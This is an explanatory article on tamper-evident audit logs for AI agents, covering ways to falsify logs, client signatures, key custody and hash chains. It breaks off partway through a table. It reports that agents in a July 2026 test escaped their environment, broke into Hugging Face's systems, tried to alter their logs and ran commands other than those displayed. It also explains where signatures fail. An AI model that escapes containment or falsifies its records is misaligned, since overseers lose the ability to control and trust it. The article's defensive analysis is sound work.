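# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI agents: client signatures, hash chains and server countersignatures

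## The log of an agent's actions and the ways it can be falsified

An audit log is a chronological record of what a computer system did, kept so that someone can check it later. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a mail account or a payment interface, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Each entry in the agent's audit log is called an audit event and records a tool call, a tool's response, a human approval, or the start or end of a session.

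Products differ in what they record as an event. The open-source package described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* writes one line for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a research system that also aims to capture file and network effects. It records only what crosses the boundary between the agent and other systems, which excludes the model's internal reasoning. Such a log can at best establish that an agent sent a payment, not why the model chose to. The log may also omit the content of messages. The sample event in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives the type of event, the actor, the recipient, the policy that applied and a reference to any approval, but includes only short fingerprints of the message and its context. The sensitive text remains in the organisation's own storage, and a later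 check needs both the text and the fingerprints.

### Who writes the log and who relies on it

A payment made by an AI agent can involve six parties. The model only receives and returns text, so when its output contains a request to pay a supplier 4,800 euros, a separate program called the client (also the harness or runtime) carries it out. The client sends the instruction to the bank, passes the bank's answer back to the model and writes an audit event about the exchange. The bank is the receiving service, the general term for any service the agent acts on. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, chooses the client's settings, holds the passwords and can replace its code. In some deployments, the client forwards its events to a log server, which checks and stores them. The verifier is whoever examines the log afterwards, such as an auditor, customer, regulator or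 court.

The receiving service has its own evidence of an agent's action. A bank that moved money, for example, can prove the transfer from its own books. The log server has only the events that the client sends, so it has no evidence of an action the client doesn't report.

Operators use these logs to find faults and to see what a run cost. Problems arise when outsiders have to rely on the logs to judge the operator, because the operator's own software wrote them. Help Net Security describes a common case in which a customer's security team asks what a vendor's agent did with the customer's data, and the vendor answers with its own account. Regulators are in a similar position where the law requires automatic logging, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

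### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 gave an idea of how long these records can be and how hard they are to obtain. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the compromise of those systems to 11–13 July in its technical report.

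Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before either company knew whose agents were responsible, described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", which had more than 17,000 events. Eleven days later the company published a longer account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), was more guarded. It covers about 17,600 actions that the company was able to recover, in some 6,280 clusters, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from "some of the agent logs", which it retrieved from an outside machine that the agents had used as a staging post, and matched them against its own platform's logs. Because only some of the agent logs were used, 17,600 is a minimum.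 "Full" in the first disclosure presumably meant everything the company had at the time.

Researchers who had OpenAI's cooperation got more complete data, but still not all of it. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked through about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a small fraction of the activity related to the attack was missing from their data.

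### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

The methods for protecting a log use a few cryptographic tools. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one log entry or an entire disk. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A verifier who noted an entry's hash on Monday can recompute it a month later, and if the two values differ, the entry has changed.

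However, the hash function is public and uses no secret, so anyone who edits an entry can also compute the hash of the edited version. A hash stored beside the entry protects against little more than disk errors, because a forger can replace both.

A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k* shared by two parties. The writer computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key and the message *m*, and the other party repeats the computation and compares the tags. An intruder who lacks *k* cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message. But verifying a tag requires the same key as creating one, so anyone who can verify a tag can also forge one. If an operator and its auditor share *k* and later disagree about an entry with a valid tag, a court cannot tell from the tag which of them wrote it.

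Digital signatures let an auditor check log entries without being able to forge them. The signer generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if somebody used the matching private key on exactly those bytes. The auditor also needs a reliable way to learn whose public key it is, since a forger can generate a key pair too.

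None of these tools stops anyone from changing a file. Unlike a tamper-proof log, which nobody could alter, a tamper-evident log can be altered, but a verifier can detect the change. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's definition likewise requires cryptography to make later modification detectable. Brömme claims only this kind of detection for the architecture in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, and leaves prevention to access control, isolation and safe tool design. To detect a change, someone has to run the check with a reference value that the forger could not reach. A failed check does not restore the original entry, so the verifier may never learn what it contained.

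### Five events and eight falsifications

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent works for twenty seconds one morning and its client writes five events.

| Event | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 10:00:00 | Session start |
| e2 | 10:00:05 | Agent reads an invoice |
| e3 | 10:00:09 | Agent pays 4,800 euros to an approved supplier |
| e4 | 10:00:14 | Agent pays 9,500 euros to an account not on the approved list |
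| e5 | 10:00:20 | Session end |

The fraudster who planted the second account number in the invoice might want to hide or excuse e4. So might the employee who set the agent's spending limit too high, or the firm itself, which has an audit coming up. They could falsify the log in eight ways.

| Falsification | What the forger does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Changes a stored event | The 9,500 euros in e4 become 950, or an approved supplier's account number replaces the real one |
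| Deletion | Removes a stored event from the middle | e1, e2, e3 and e5 remain |
| Truncation | Cuts off the end of the log | The log stops after e3, as if the client had crashed |
| Rewriting the whole log | Produces a new log from the first event on and puts it in place of the old one | A fresh log with a harmless e4, every hash and signature recomputed |
| Backdating | Gives an event an earlier time than its true one | A manager approves the payment at 15:00, after the bank has queried it, and the log shows the approval at 10:00:12 |
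| Split view | Shows different versions to different readers | The finance department sees five events, the auditor four |
| Omission | Never records the event | The client makes the payment and writes nothing about it |
| Fabrication | Records an event that did not happen | The log contains a manager's approval at 10:00:12 that no manager ever gave |

Deletion and omission can leave the same four lines in the log. If e4 was deleted, it was once recorded, so a backup, a hash or another party's copy may still reveal it. If the client omitted e4, no trace of it ever entered the logging system, so that system contains nothing to check the log against. Auditors distinguish integrity, which means that the entries have not changed since they were fixed, from completeness, which means that every event that should be in the log is in it. A log can therefore have integrity even though the client omitted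 e4.

A client that pays 9,500 euros but records 950 in e4 at the moment of payment has omitted one event and fabricated another. It has not edited the log, because no true entry ever existed. Brömme describes the same danger in a compromised runtime, which could suppress the real communication and submit a benign substitute for sealing. Backdating differs from fabrication because the event did happen; the manager in the example approved the payment, but five hours late.

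Forgers can also combine methods. Deleting e4 leaves the log's total 9,500 euros below the amount that left the firm's account. If the forger also changes e3 from 4,800 to 14,300 euros, the totals match, and only someone who compares individual payments with the bank statement will notice. An accident can also look like forgery, because a client that loses power at 10:00:10 leaves the same three events as a deliberate truncation.

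### Who might attempt them

An outsider with access to the storage, perhaps through a stolen password, can change anything in the files. If the log is unprotected, the outsider can carry out most of the falsifications listed, but not omission, because the client had already written e4 when the outsider gained access.

A storage administrator has the same powers legitimately, along with access to the backups and plenty of time. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that ordinary agent traces are stored in conventional databases, where an administrator can alter or delete a record unnoticed. A June 2026 survey of the official documentation of eleven tracing tools found none that gave stored traces cryptographic tamper evidence. The survey comes from the developer of a rival system and relies on documentation rather than tests, but any error would be easy to show.

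The agent itself is a less familiar adversary, but it can change the log with an ordinary file command if the client keeps the log in a directory that the agent's tools can write to. OpenAI reports that models involved in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, but that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Redwood Research describes agents that modified some action logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. Some of the main record was still inaccurate, even though it was out of the agents' reach. METR found small-scale spoofing, in which an agent ran a different command from the one displayed, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

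The operator controls the client, so it can falsify an event before any protection applies. It can configure the client to leave certain payments out of the log or to record approvals that nobody gave. It usually controls the signing key as well. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that, in *NovaFabric*, whoever has custody of the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

A log server without the client's private key cannot produce new events in the client's name. It can still drop events it has received, misstate when they arrived, cut off the end of the log, or serve one version to the auditor and another to everyone else.

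Several of these parties may also act together, even without a conspiracy. A firm that runs both the agent and the log server combines the powers of two adversaries, and it also employs the storage administrator. If such a firm decides to remove e4, the bank's record is the most likely to survive.

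## How the client signs an event and what the signature proves

If the client signs each event before it reaches the log servers and storage administrators, neither can change the 9,500-euro amount in e4, the payment to an unapproved account, without invalidating the signature.

### From record to signature

The client starts by building the record. Most formats for agent logs use JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a field name. In JSON, e4 might look like this:

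```
{
  "agent": "purchasing-agent-1",
  "session": "s-0914",
  "seq": 4,
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:00:14Z",
  "service": "bank.example",
  "tool": "bank.pay",
  "args": {"amount": 9500.00, "currency": "EUR", "to": "ACCT-7731"},
  "nonce": "8f1c07...e2"
}
```

Here "seq" is the event's position in the session, and "nonce" is a random value that the client uses only once.

A signature applies to exact bytes, and JSON allows many spellings of the same record. Two programs might write three of e4's values like this:

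```
{"tool":"bank.pay","amount":9500.00,"seq":4}
{"amount": 9500, "seq": 4, "tool": "bank.pay"}
```

Any JSON parser gets the same values from both lines. But the lines are 44 and 46 bytes long and differ from the third byte on, so SHA-256 gives two unrelated hashes. A database that returned the record in the other layout would make a genuine event look forged.

Canonicalization solves this by converting every spelling into one fixed byte sequence. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out the method that most of the agent-log formats discussed here use. Their document, RFC 8785, is an informational specification and not an official internet standard. JCS removes the spaces between elements, writes numbers and text in one prescribed way, sorts the field names at every level and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both lines above become the same 41 bytes:

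```
{"amount":9500,"seq":4,"tool":"bank.pay"}
```

The method forbids duplicate field names in a record, since one program might read `{"amount":950,"amount":9500}` as 950 and another as 9,500. It treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991. The payment references 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would therefore produce the same bytes, and a forger could replace one with the other without invalidating the signature. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text to avoid this.

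The client then hashes and signs the canonical bytes:

```
m = JCS(record without its signature)
h = SHA-256(m)
s = Sign(private key, h)
```

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format for AI agents, prescribes these steps with the ECDSA P-256 signature algorithm. The client adds the 64-byte signature to the record as a new field. Sharif puts the total time at about 2 milliseconds per record on ordinary hardware, which is negligible next to the time a bank transfer takes.

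Ed25519, the other common algorithm, takes *m* itself and does its own hashing. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) forbids hashing *m* beforehand. An earlier version of that draft contradicted itself on this, so two programs that followed different sections would have rejected each other's genuine signatures.

Ed25519 relies on a calculation that is easy in only one direction. Anyone can multiply a fixed point *B* on an elliptic curve by a whole number *a* to get another point, *A* = *aB*, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *A*. The signer keeps *a* secret and publishes *A*. To sign *m*, the signer derives another secret number *r* from the private key and *m*, and computes:

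```
R = rB
S = r + H(R, A, m) · a
```

*H* is a hash function whose output is treated as a number, and the arithmetic for *S* wraps around at a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*). The verifier knows neither secret number but can check that *SB* = *R* + *H*(*R*, *A*, *m*) · *A*, which holds for the original message because *A* = *aB*. Changing 9,500 to 950 changes the hash, and a forger who doesn't know *a* cannot compute an *S* that satisfies the equation for the new message.

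To check e4, the verifier removes the signature field, canonicalizes the rest and checks the signature with the client's public key. That key has to come from outside the record, such as from a file the auditor obtained earlier. Farley calls a signature checked against a key from inside the record worse than no signature, because a forger can supply both. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a portable archive that contains the log, the signature, the public key and the program that verifies them. A forger could replace all four, and Stone acknowledges that the key in the archive is self-asserted.

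### What the signature has to cover

Verification succeeds on whatever bytes the client chose to sign. A forger can edit any field outside the signature without the key.

| Field outside the signature | What the forger can do |
|---|---|
| Agent | Attribute the payment to another agent that shares the key |
| Session | Move e4 into another day's session |
| Sequence number | Swap e3 and e4, or remove e4 and renumber e5 |
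| Tool and arguments | Turn 9,500 euros into 950 |
| Receiving service | Pass off a payment on the bank's test system as a real one |
| Time | Move a 15:00 approval to 10:00:12 |

Stone's format has a gap of this kind because no hash includes the inputs, outputs or error message. Each row's hash is computed from the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost of the action, time and previous hash, and the signature covers a combined hash of all the rows. If the client recorded e4 in this format, the amount and the account number would be among the inputs. Someone could change both, and the chain and the signature would still verify, although the draft says that a change to any field can be detected.

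Stone also joins the seven values with colons instead of canonicalizing them. Session "s1" with action type "x:pay" therefore gives the same string as session "s1:x" with action type "pay". JCS avoids this ambiguity because the quotation marks and field names stay in the signed text.

Farley's receipts must name the tool and the decision, such as "allow", but a digest of the arguments is optional. A receipt with only the required fields would fit the 4,800-euro payment as well as the 9,500-euro one. To protect personal data, Sharif requires a hash of the arguments and forbids including the arguments themselves. However, an outsider who knows the firm's suppliers can still discover the arguments by hashing plausible combinations of account and amount until one matches. Farley's optional method for hiding fields counters such guessing by adding at least 16 random bytes to each value before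 hashing.

### Replay of an old signed event

In a replay, a forger presents an old signed event as a new one. The signature is genuine, so the forger does not need the key. Suppose a manager approved a 9,500-euro payment on Monday, and the client signed a record containing only the tool, the amount and the word "approved". The forger could copy that record into the log just before e4, and it would verify. If the signature also covers the session and the sequence number, the copy will not match its new position in the log. Signing a hash of the payment request as well would stop anyone from using the approval for a different payment in the same session.

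A nonce lets a verifier find exact copies easily by checking for duplicates. Sharif asks for at least 128 bits of randomness but makes the field optional, and verifiers may reject a nonce that occurs twice in a session. Farley's format has neither a nonce nor a sequence number. Farley suggests rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when they are presented as proof of current permission, but an auditor cannot apply that rule to last year's log.

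Replay can also repeat an action. If the bank accepts signed payment requests, an attacker who captured the request behind e3 could resend it and have the supplier paid twice. Signet, an open-source signing tool for agents, offers a check that a receiving service can run before it executes a call. The service confirms that the signer's key is on a list of trusted keys, that the request was meant for this service, and that the nonce is not in a stored list of used nonces. The stored list has to survive a restart, or an attacker could resend an old request afterwards.

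### Signature or message authentication code

A message authentication code is enough when the same program writes the records and checks them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses one to detect when a language model invents tool results. After each tool call, the client writes a "receipt" containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. It authenticates the receipt with a message authentication code (HMAC-SHA-256), using a key that the model never receives. The model gets the tool's output and an identifier for the receipt. When the model later tells the user that a search found five emails, the client compares the claim with the receipt.

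Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. It caught 94.2 per cent of the invented tool calls and 87.6 per cent of the wrong counts, and it raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the clean scenarios. Basu acknowledges that real models may make subtler errors than the planted ones.

The printed formula for the code leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although the text says that changing the number would invalidate the receipt. If the software follows the formula, anyone with write access to the stored receipts could change the recorded number of results from three to five. Only a verifier who still had the tool's raw output could detect the change, by checking the output against its hash and counting the results.

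Basu calls the receipts unforgeable, and the model cannot forge them as long as the key stays secret. An outside auditor would need a client signature instead, because anyone who can check a message authentication code can also forge one.

Some model providers also sign their models' output, but *Beyond Training* (2026) classes these signatures as proof for the provider and not for third parties. According to the paper, Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks so that its own interface can recognise them when a client sends them back. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and also signs the model's requests for tool calls. Even if third parties could use these signatures as evidence, they would concern what the model requested, while e4 records what the client did with the request.

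### Where the key is kept

The least protected arrangement stores the signing key where the agent's tools can reach it. An early version of Signet runs inside the client, wraps the connection to the tools and signs each call with Ed25519. It keeps the keys in the user's home directory, in files that only that user's account can read. This keeps out other users of the machine, but not an agent whose command-line tool runs under the same account. Signet encrypts the key files by default, but on unattended machines the passphrase can come from an environment variable, which the agent's commands may also be able to read. A model that obtained the key could sign any event, and so could an attacker who had taken control of the model through a malicious document.

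Basu's arrangement keeps the key in the client's memory, away from the model and its tools. The model can still cause true events by making real calls, but it cannot get an invented event signed unless it breaks into the client. Anyone who can alter the client's code, including the operator and an attacker who has taken over the machine, can get invented events signed.

An operator can also move signing into a sidecar, a separate process beside the client. This helps little if the sidecar signs whatever the client submits, because a compromised client can submit a false e4. A sidecar that carries the traffic to the bank can instead write the event from what it observes. The client then cannot pay 9,500 euros through the sidecar and have it record 950, though the client may still find another route to the bank. Agent Receipts (2026), an open-source project, includes a proxy that could do this.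 *Aegis*, the system in *Auditable Agents* (2026), intercepts tool calls before they run and signs a record of each one. It worked with 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test, which suggests that intercepting calls this way is practical.

Whoever administers the sidecar can still make it sign a false event. Sharif recommends an independent recorder for better-authenticated agents and argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. In Sharif's example, however, the gateway that writes the log and the payment agent have identifiers under the same company's name. If that company administers both, its incentives also apply to the gateway, even though the gateway may be independent of the agent.

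Hardware security modules and cloud key services never release the private key. The client sends them data and gets a signature back, so an intruder on the client cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The intruder can still get false events signed for as long as the access lasts.

Asqav is a signing service for agent events. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes it as a software library that attaches a signature to each action, but the library contains no signing key. According to Asqav's documentation, the company's servers generate the keys and sign the events, and the client identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who has the API key can request a signature, and an insider who controls Asqav's signing system could too.

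In its cloud mode, Asqav receives only a hash of the event and a few labels, such as the agent and the tool. This keeps the customer's data private, but it also prevents the service from checking whether the amount in the event is 9,500 euros or 950. Clients without a connection can queue events in a local folder and send them later. Since the servers do the signing, a queued event is presumably an ordinary, editable file until the client sends it.

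### The claim a valid signature supports

A valid signature on e4 shows that someone able to use this key signed exactly these bytes at some time. Whether the signer was the client acting normally depends on who else could use the key. The bytes include a time, but the client wrote it, and anyone with the key can sign "10:00:12" at 15:00. Signet's documentation therefore slightly overstates what its signatures prove when it includes a call "at time T".

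Even an honestly reported timestamp may not be the time of signing. In Sharif's example of a 500-pound payment, a record marked as written after execution has a timestamp of 14:00:00.320 and a duration of 890 milliseconds. The gateway therefore cannot have completed that record before 14:00:01.210.

The signature also does not prove that the payment went through. A client that signs before it contacts the bank records only that it intended to pay, and the bank may refuse. Farley warns verifiers not to treat a signed "allow" as evidence that the tool ran, and Asqav attaches the same warning to its receipts.

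Signatures are more effective against a forger who lacks the key and cannot get the client to sign, such as a storage administrator. The table below assumes that every event contains the signed fields listed earlier, including the sequence number, and that the verifier rejects unsigned events. If the verifier accepted unsigned events, the administrator could edit e4 and delete its signature. Sharif and Stone both make signatures optional, so a verifier has to know in advance that this client signs every event.

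| Falsification | Does the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Editing | Yes. The altered bytes no longer match the signature. |
| Deletion | Only through the gap in the sequence numbers, from 3 to 5. |
| Truncation | No. The signatures on e1 to e3 remain valid, and the missing session end could be a crash. |
| Rewriting the whole log | Yes, if the new log contains anything the client did not sign. |
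| Backdating | Yes, if someone changes the time after signing. No, if the client signed a false time. |
| Split view | No. A reader who gets only e1 to e4 sees four valid signatures. |
| Omission | No. There is no event to check. |
| Fabrication | Yes for a new event. A replayed one shows up through its session, sequence number or nonce. |

Without signed sequence numbers, the administrator could also delete e4 unnoticed, since e1, e2, e3 and e5 would still verify. Farley's receipts and the sample receipt in Signet's documentation have no sequence number, but both formats can instead link each event to the previous one by a hash.

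## Why a client signature alone does not make a record trustworthy

Inferring what an agent did from valid client signatures on every event in its log requires six further premises. Many readers of a signed log would make this inference. Signet's developers advertise their signing tool with the line "Know exactly what your agent did, when, and prove it," which relies on the same inference. Further down the page, they concede that a receipt does not prove that the tool server carried out the call, or that the person named as the agent's owner controls the key.

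1. Only the client could use the signing key.
2. The client signed only what happened.
3. The client signed everything that happened.
4. The client signed each event at the time stated in it.
5. Only one set of signed events exists for the session.
6. The set shown to the verifier is the whole set.

If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premise that only one set exists is necessary because, without it, a reader could receive all of one set and nothing of another, so "the whole set" would have no definite meaning.

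Checking the signatures tests none of these premises, because the inputs to Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) do not depend on who else has the key, what the bank did, what the clock showed or which other events the client signed. The purchasing agent's session of 14 September, which included the 9,500-euro payment e4 to an unapproved account, gives a counterexample to each premise. In every case, all the signatures verify against the client's genuine public key.

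### Someone else uses the key

Suppose an employee copied the client's key file in the spring and, after the bank queries e4, uses the copy to sign a manager's approval in the client's name. No test on the signature can reveal this, because Ed25519 computes a signature from the key and the message alone. The employee's signature would be identical to the one the client would have made on the same record. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a software vendor's draft format for signed agent records, lists several attacks by people who hold some other trusted key. It treats an attacker who signs with the agent's own key as a problem the format cannot address.

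Even a key that nobody has copied is usually under the operator's control. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven tools and draft formats for agent receipts and scores all of them "no" on signing by the receiving service. Figuera is promoting a rival system, and the score is harsh on Signet, because the paper also reports that from version 0.4 the tool server can sign its responses with its own key. In the other six, the signer is the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway on the operator's side. Even if only the client could use the key in these systems, the key is still in the hands of the operator's side, and the operator is the party under examination.

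### False events and missing events

If the client has sole use of the key and pays 9,500 euros but writes 950 in e4 before signing, the signature is genuine even though the amount is false.

A signed event need not correspond to any action. Signet's command-line program takes a tool's name and parameters and can return a signed receipt without calling the tool. Anyone who can run the program with the client's key can produce a signed record of a 950-euro payment that never took place.

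Approvals are even easier to invent, because no money moves when a manager approves something. In Toraman's format, the approver's name is text covered by the issuer's signature, so a record that names a false approver, even someone who has never held a key, still verifies. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's signed log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. The log entry shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a confirmation under that user's account.

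The client can also pay the 9,500 euros without signing a receipt for the payment. It then numbers the session-end record 4, so the auditor sees four valid signatures and no gap. This is easy to do because Signet signs the calls that pass through a wrapped connection, and a client that also opened an ordinary connection to the bank could pay through it without producing a receipt.

In Zhao's example of a suspected omission, the agent's log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route outside the log, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email. An auditor can use a second record to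 detect a problem that the signatures could not reveal, but that record needs enough detail to identify the agent.

### A false time

On Tuesday, 15 September, a manager approves the payment at the firm's request. The client signs the approval with Monday's date and the time 10:00:12, two seconds before the payment. To make room for the approval, it re-signs e4 and the session end as events 5 and 6. The log now has six events with consecutive numbers and increasing timestamps.

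With less effort, a forger could add the approval after the session end, even though its timestamp would be eight seconds earlier than the previous event's. The log would still be valid under Toraman's format, because the format orders events by sequence number and places no condition on timestamps, which the signer chooses.

Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warned that a time stated by the signer gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its accuracy. Barker recommends a timestamp signed by a trusted authority. If the signer obtains the timestamp first and includes it in the message before signing, it proves that the signature was made after the timestamp, but not how long after. The firm could save a timestamp from 10:00:12 on Monday and put it into Tuesday's approval. To rule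 out backdating, the authority has to stamp the finished signature, which shows that the signature already existed at that moment. NIST (2025) has since proposed withdrawing the document because outside standards cover timestamping more fully, but this does not affect the reasoning.

### Two sets of events, or part of one

A client can sign more than one history of the same session. Suppose it signs all five events for the finance department. It signs a separate set for the auditor, with only the session start, the invoice, the 4,800-euro payment and a session end numbered 4. Each set has a beginning, an end and consecutive numbers.

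The auditor has the same four events as when the client never signs e4, but this time the finance department has a signed e4 in its files. If the auditor and the finance department compared their copies, they would find two different signed events with the number 4, which is strong evidence that someone with the key signed two histories. Toraman notes that a verifier can detect such a fork only when someone presents both branches together. A firm that wants to hide e4 will not do that, and an auditor has no particular reason to ask the finance department for its copy.

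Withholding an event requires no key. Whoever assembles the bundle for the auditor can leave out e4, though the sequence numbers would show a gap. Leaving out both e4 and e5 would look like a crash. Leaving out the whole session leaves not even that clue, because the numbering restarts in each session.

A log server can also withhold records from a reader who searches it. Figuera describes a log that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, each of which passes every cryptographic check. Some signed events may never have been in the log, since Signet has an option to sign an action without logging it. Toraman therefore forbids verifiers from treating a set of records as complete just because they find no faults in it.

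### What could supply each premise

Different remedies apply to different premises, and some are only partial.

| Premise | How it fails in the example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client could use the key | An employee signs with a copied key | Safer key storage, in part; changing keys regularly can protect events signed before a theft |
| The client signed only what happened | The client signs 950 euros instead of 9,500 | The bank's record of the payment; for an approval, the manager's own signature |
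| The client signed everything that happened | The client pays and never signs e4 | The bank's record of the payment |
| The client signed at the stated time | The client signs Tuesday's approval with Monday's time | A countersignature with the log server's time |
| Only one set exists | The finance department gets five events, the auditor four | A witness that compares what different readers receive |
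| The set shown is the whole set | Someone leaves e4 out of the bundle | A hash chain for gaps in the middle; a chain head held by another party for a missing end |

The chain, the countersignature and the witness apply only to events the client has already signed. They can fix the content, order and latest possible signing time of those events, but they cannot correct a payment of 9,500 that the client recorded as 950, or add an event e4 that the client never wrote. Zhao proves a formal version of this for omitted actions. Only someone who observed the payment independently can correct the client's account of it.

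A second signature also adds little if the same firm controls both keys. If the purchasing firm ran the log server, it could set the server's clock back and countersign Tuesday's approval with a timestamp of 10:00:12 on Monday. Toraman proposes that a verifier report how the two signers are related: one shared key, separate keys under one administrator, separate roles in one organisation, separate organisations, or unknown. Only separate organisations count as independent. Toraman also wants the verifier to determine the relationship from its own information, since a firm could falsely describe its two signers as independent.

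This part of the draft is analysis and not yet a requirement, but the distinction is useful when someone describes a log as "countersigned". The bank's payment record counts as independent on this scale because the bank is a separate organisation. A payment record from the firm's own accounting system would not count as independent, although it might still expose a careless forgery.

### When a client signature is enough

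Some readers don't need all these additions. Suppose the purchasing firm stores its logs with a cloud provider and uses them only to find faults in its own agent. The firm runs the client and has no reason to deceive itself. It worries that the provider's staff might change a record, and the signatures would reveal such a change.

The provider can still withhold events, so the signatures do not show that the set of events is complete. But the firm trusts its client, which can keep a short list of sessions and the last sequence number in each. With that list, the firm can detect a missing payment, a missing session end or a missing session. Outside witnesses would add little, and they would not help with unintentional errors, because a client with a bug can put a valid signature on the wrong amount.

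The same log becomes inadequate when the firm gives it to a customer who suspects the firm, because that customer has no reason to trust the client that signed it.

The signatures are useful even to such a reader, because they commit the firm to what it has admitted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, has each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. It treats these signatures as the participant's commitment to the accuracy of the record, not as proof that an action happened.

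Suppose the firm has told the auditor that its agent pays only approved suppliers, and the log contains an honestly signed e4. The auditor can show that the claim is false by comparing the account number in e4 with that day's list of approved suppliers, even if the rest of the log is missing. Zhao makes the same point about the email to the press address. The agent's entry shows that it sent the email. If the permission server's log is complete and contains no approval, that one email contradicts the claim that a person approved every email. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence about all of them.

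A signed log is therefore more useful for refuting an operator's claims than for confirming them. The refutation holds only if the operator did not invent the damaging event, and Zhao's model assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take. That assumption is plausible for a 9,500-euro payment to an unapproved account, which the firm would gain nothing by inventing, but much less plausible for a harmless 950-euro payment that makes the day's accounts balance.

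The firm might reply that somebody else used its key, but that would cast doubt on every other event signed with the key, including those the firm wants the auditor to believe. If the firm had instead signed 950 euros, and the auditor obtained a bank statement showing 9,500, the signature would make it hard for the firm to blame the false figure on a database fault. The firm would have to explain why its own client signed the figure, or argue that someone had broken into the client.

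However, an operator who expects this has a reason to leave damaging events unsigned. The signature makes false statements riskier, but it does not discourage the operator from omitting events.

### What a hardware-held key adds

One defense against key copying is to keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it. The employee who copied files in the spring would then have had no key to take home. An intruder would need continued access to get events signed, so after a break-in the firm would have to investigate only the period of that access. If the key is copied, every later signature is open to doubt.

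But the device signs whatever the client sends it. With ECDSA, the client can send a 32-byte hash instead of the event, and the device cannot tell from the hash whether the payment was 950 euros or 9,500. With Ed25519, the device may receive the whole event, but it has no connection to the bank and so cannot check the recorded amount against the actual payment. It will also sign a separate set of events for the auditor if the client sends one. If the client pays without recording e4, the device receives nothing to sign.

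A more capable device could give better evidence of time and order by adding its own clock reading and a running count to everything it signed. Tuesday's approval would then carry Tuesday's time. If the finance department's five events were numbered 1 to 5, the auditor's four would be numbered 6 to 9, and the auditor could ask what the device signed before number 6. This would work only if the operator could not reset the device and the auditor rejected signatures from any other device. Even then, the device would still sign the false amount and miss the unrecorded payment.

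The device could also refuse to sign for any client whose code did not match an approved version, so the operator could not substitute a dishonest client unnoticed. The auditor would instead have to trust the approved code and its settings, and would still need to know that the agent had no other route to the bank.

Hardware helps more with approvals if the manager holds the device. Toraman describes having the approver's own device sign a decision tied to one action. The client cannot invent an approval because it does not have the device's signing key, and it cannot reuse one for another payment because each approval is tied to a single action. The signature still does not show that the manager was holding the device, or read and understood the request. A manager who wants to help the firm can also backdate an approval by signing on Tuesday and writing Monday's time.

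## How hash chaining links events and what it leaves undetected

A client signature protects each event separately. A hash chain also protects the order of events, because each event contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the purchasing agent's client chains its five events and a forger removes e4, the 9,500-euro payment. The hash stored in e5 then doesn't match e3, the event now before it.

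### The chain for five events

In Sharif's draft log format, the client computes the link like this:

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical bytes of record N-1)
```

The canonical bytes come from JCS, which converts equivalent JSON records to identical bytes. The first event has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is null. For each later event, the client hashes the complete previous record, including its signature, stores the result in the new record's `prev_hash` and then signs the new record. The signature on e5 therefore covers the hash of e4.

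The table uses fictitious hashes of four characters; real ones have 64.

| Event | Content | prev_hash | Hash of the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Session start | null | 3a7f |
| e2 | Agent reads an invoice | 3a7f | c210 |
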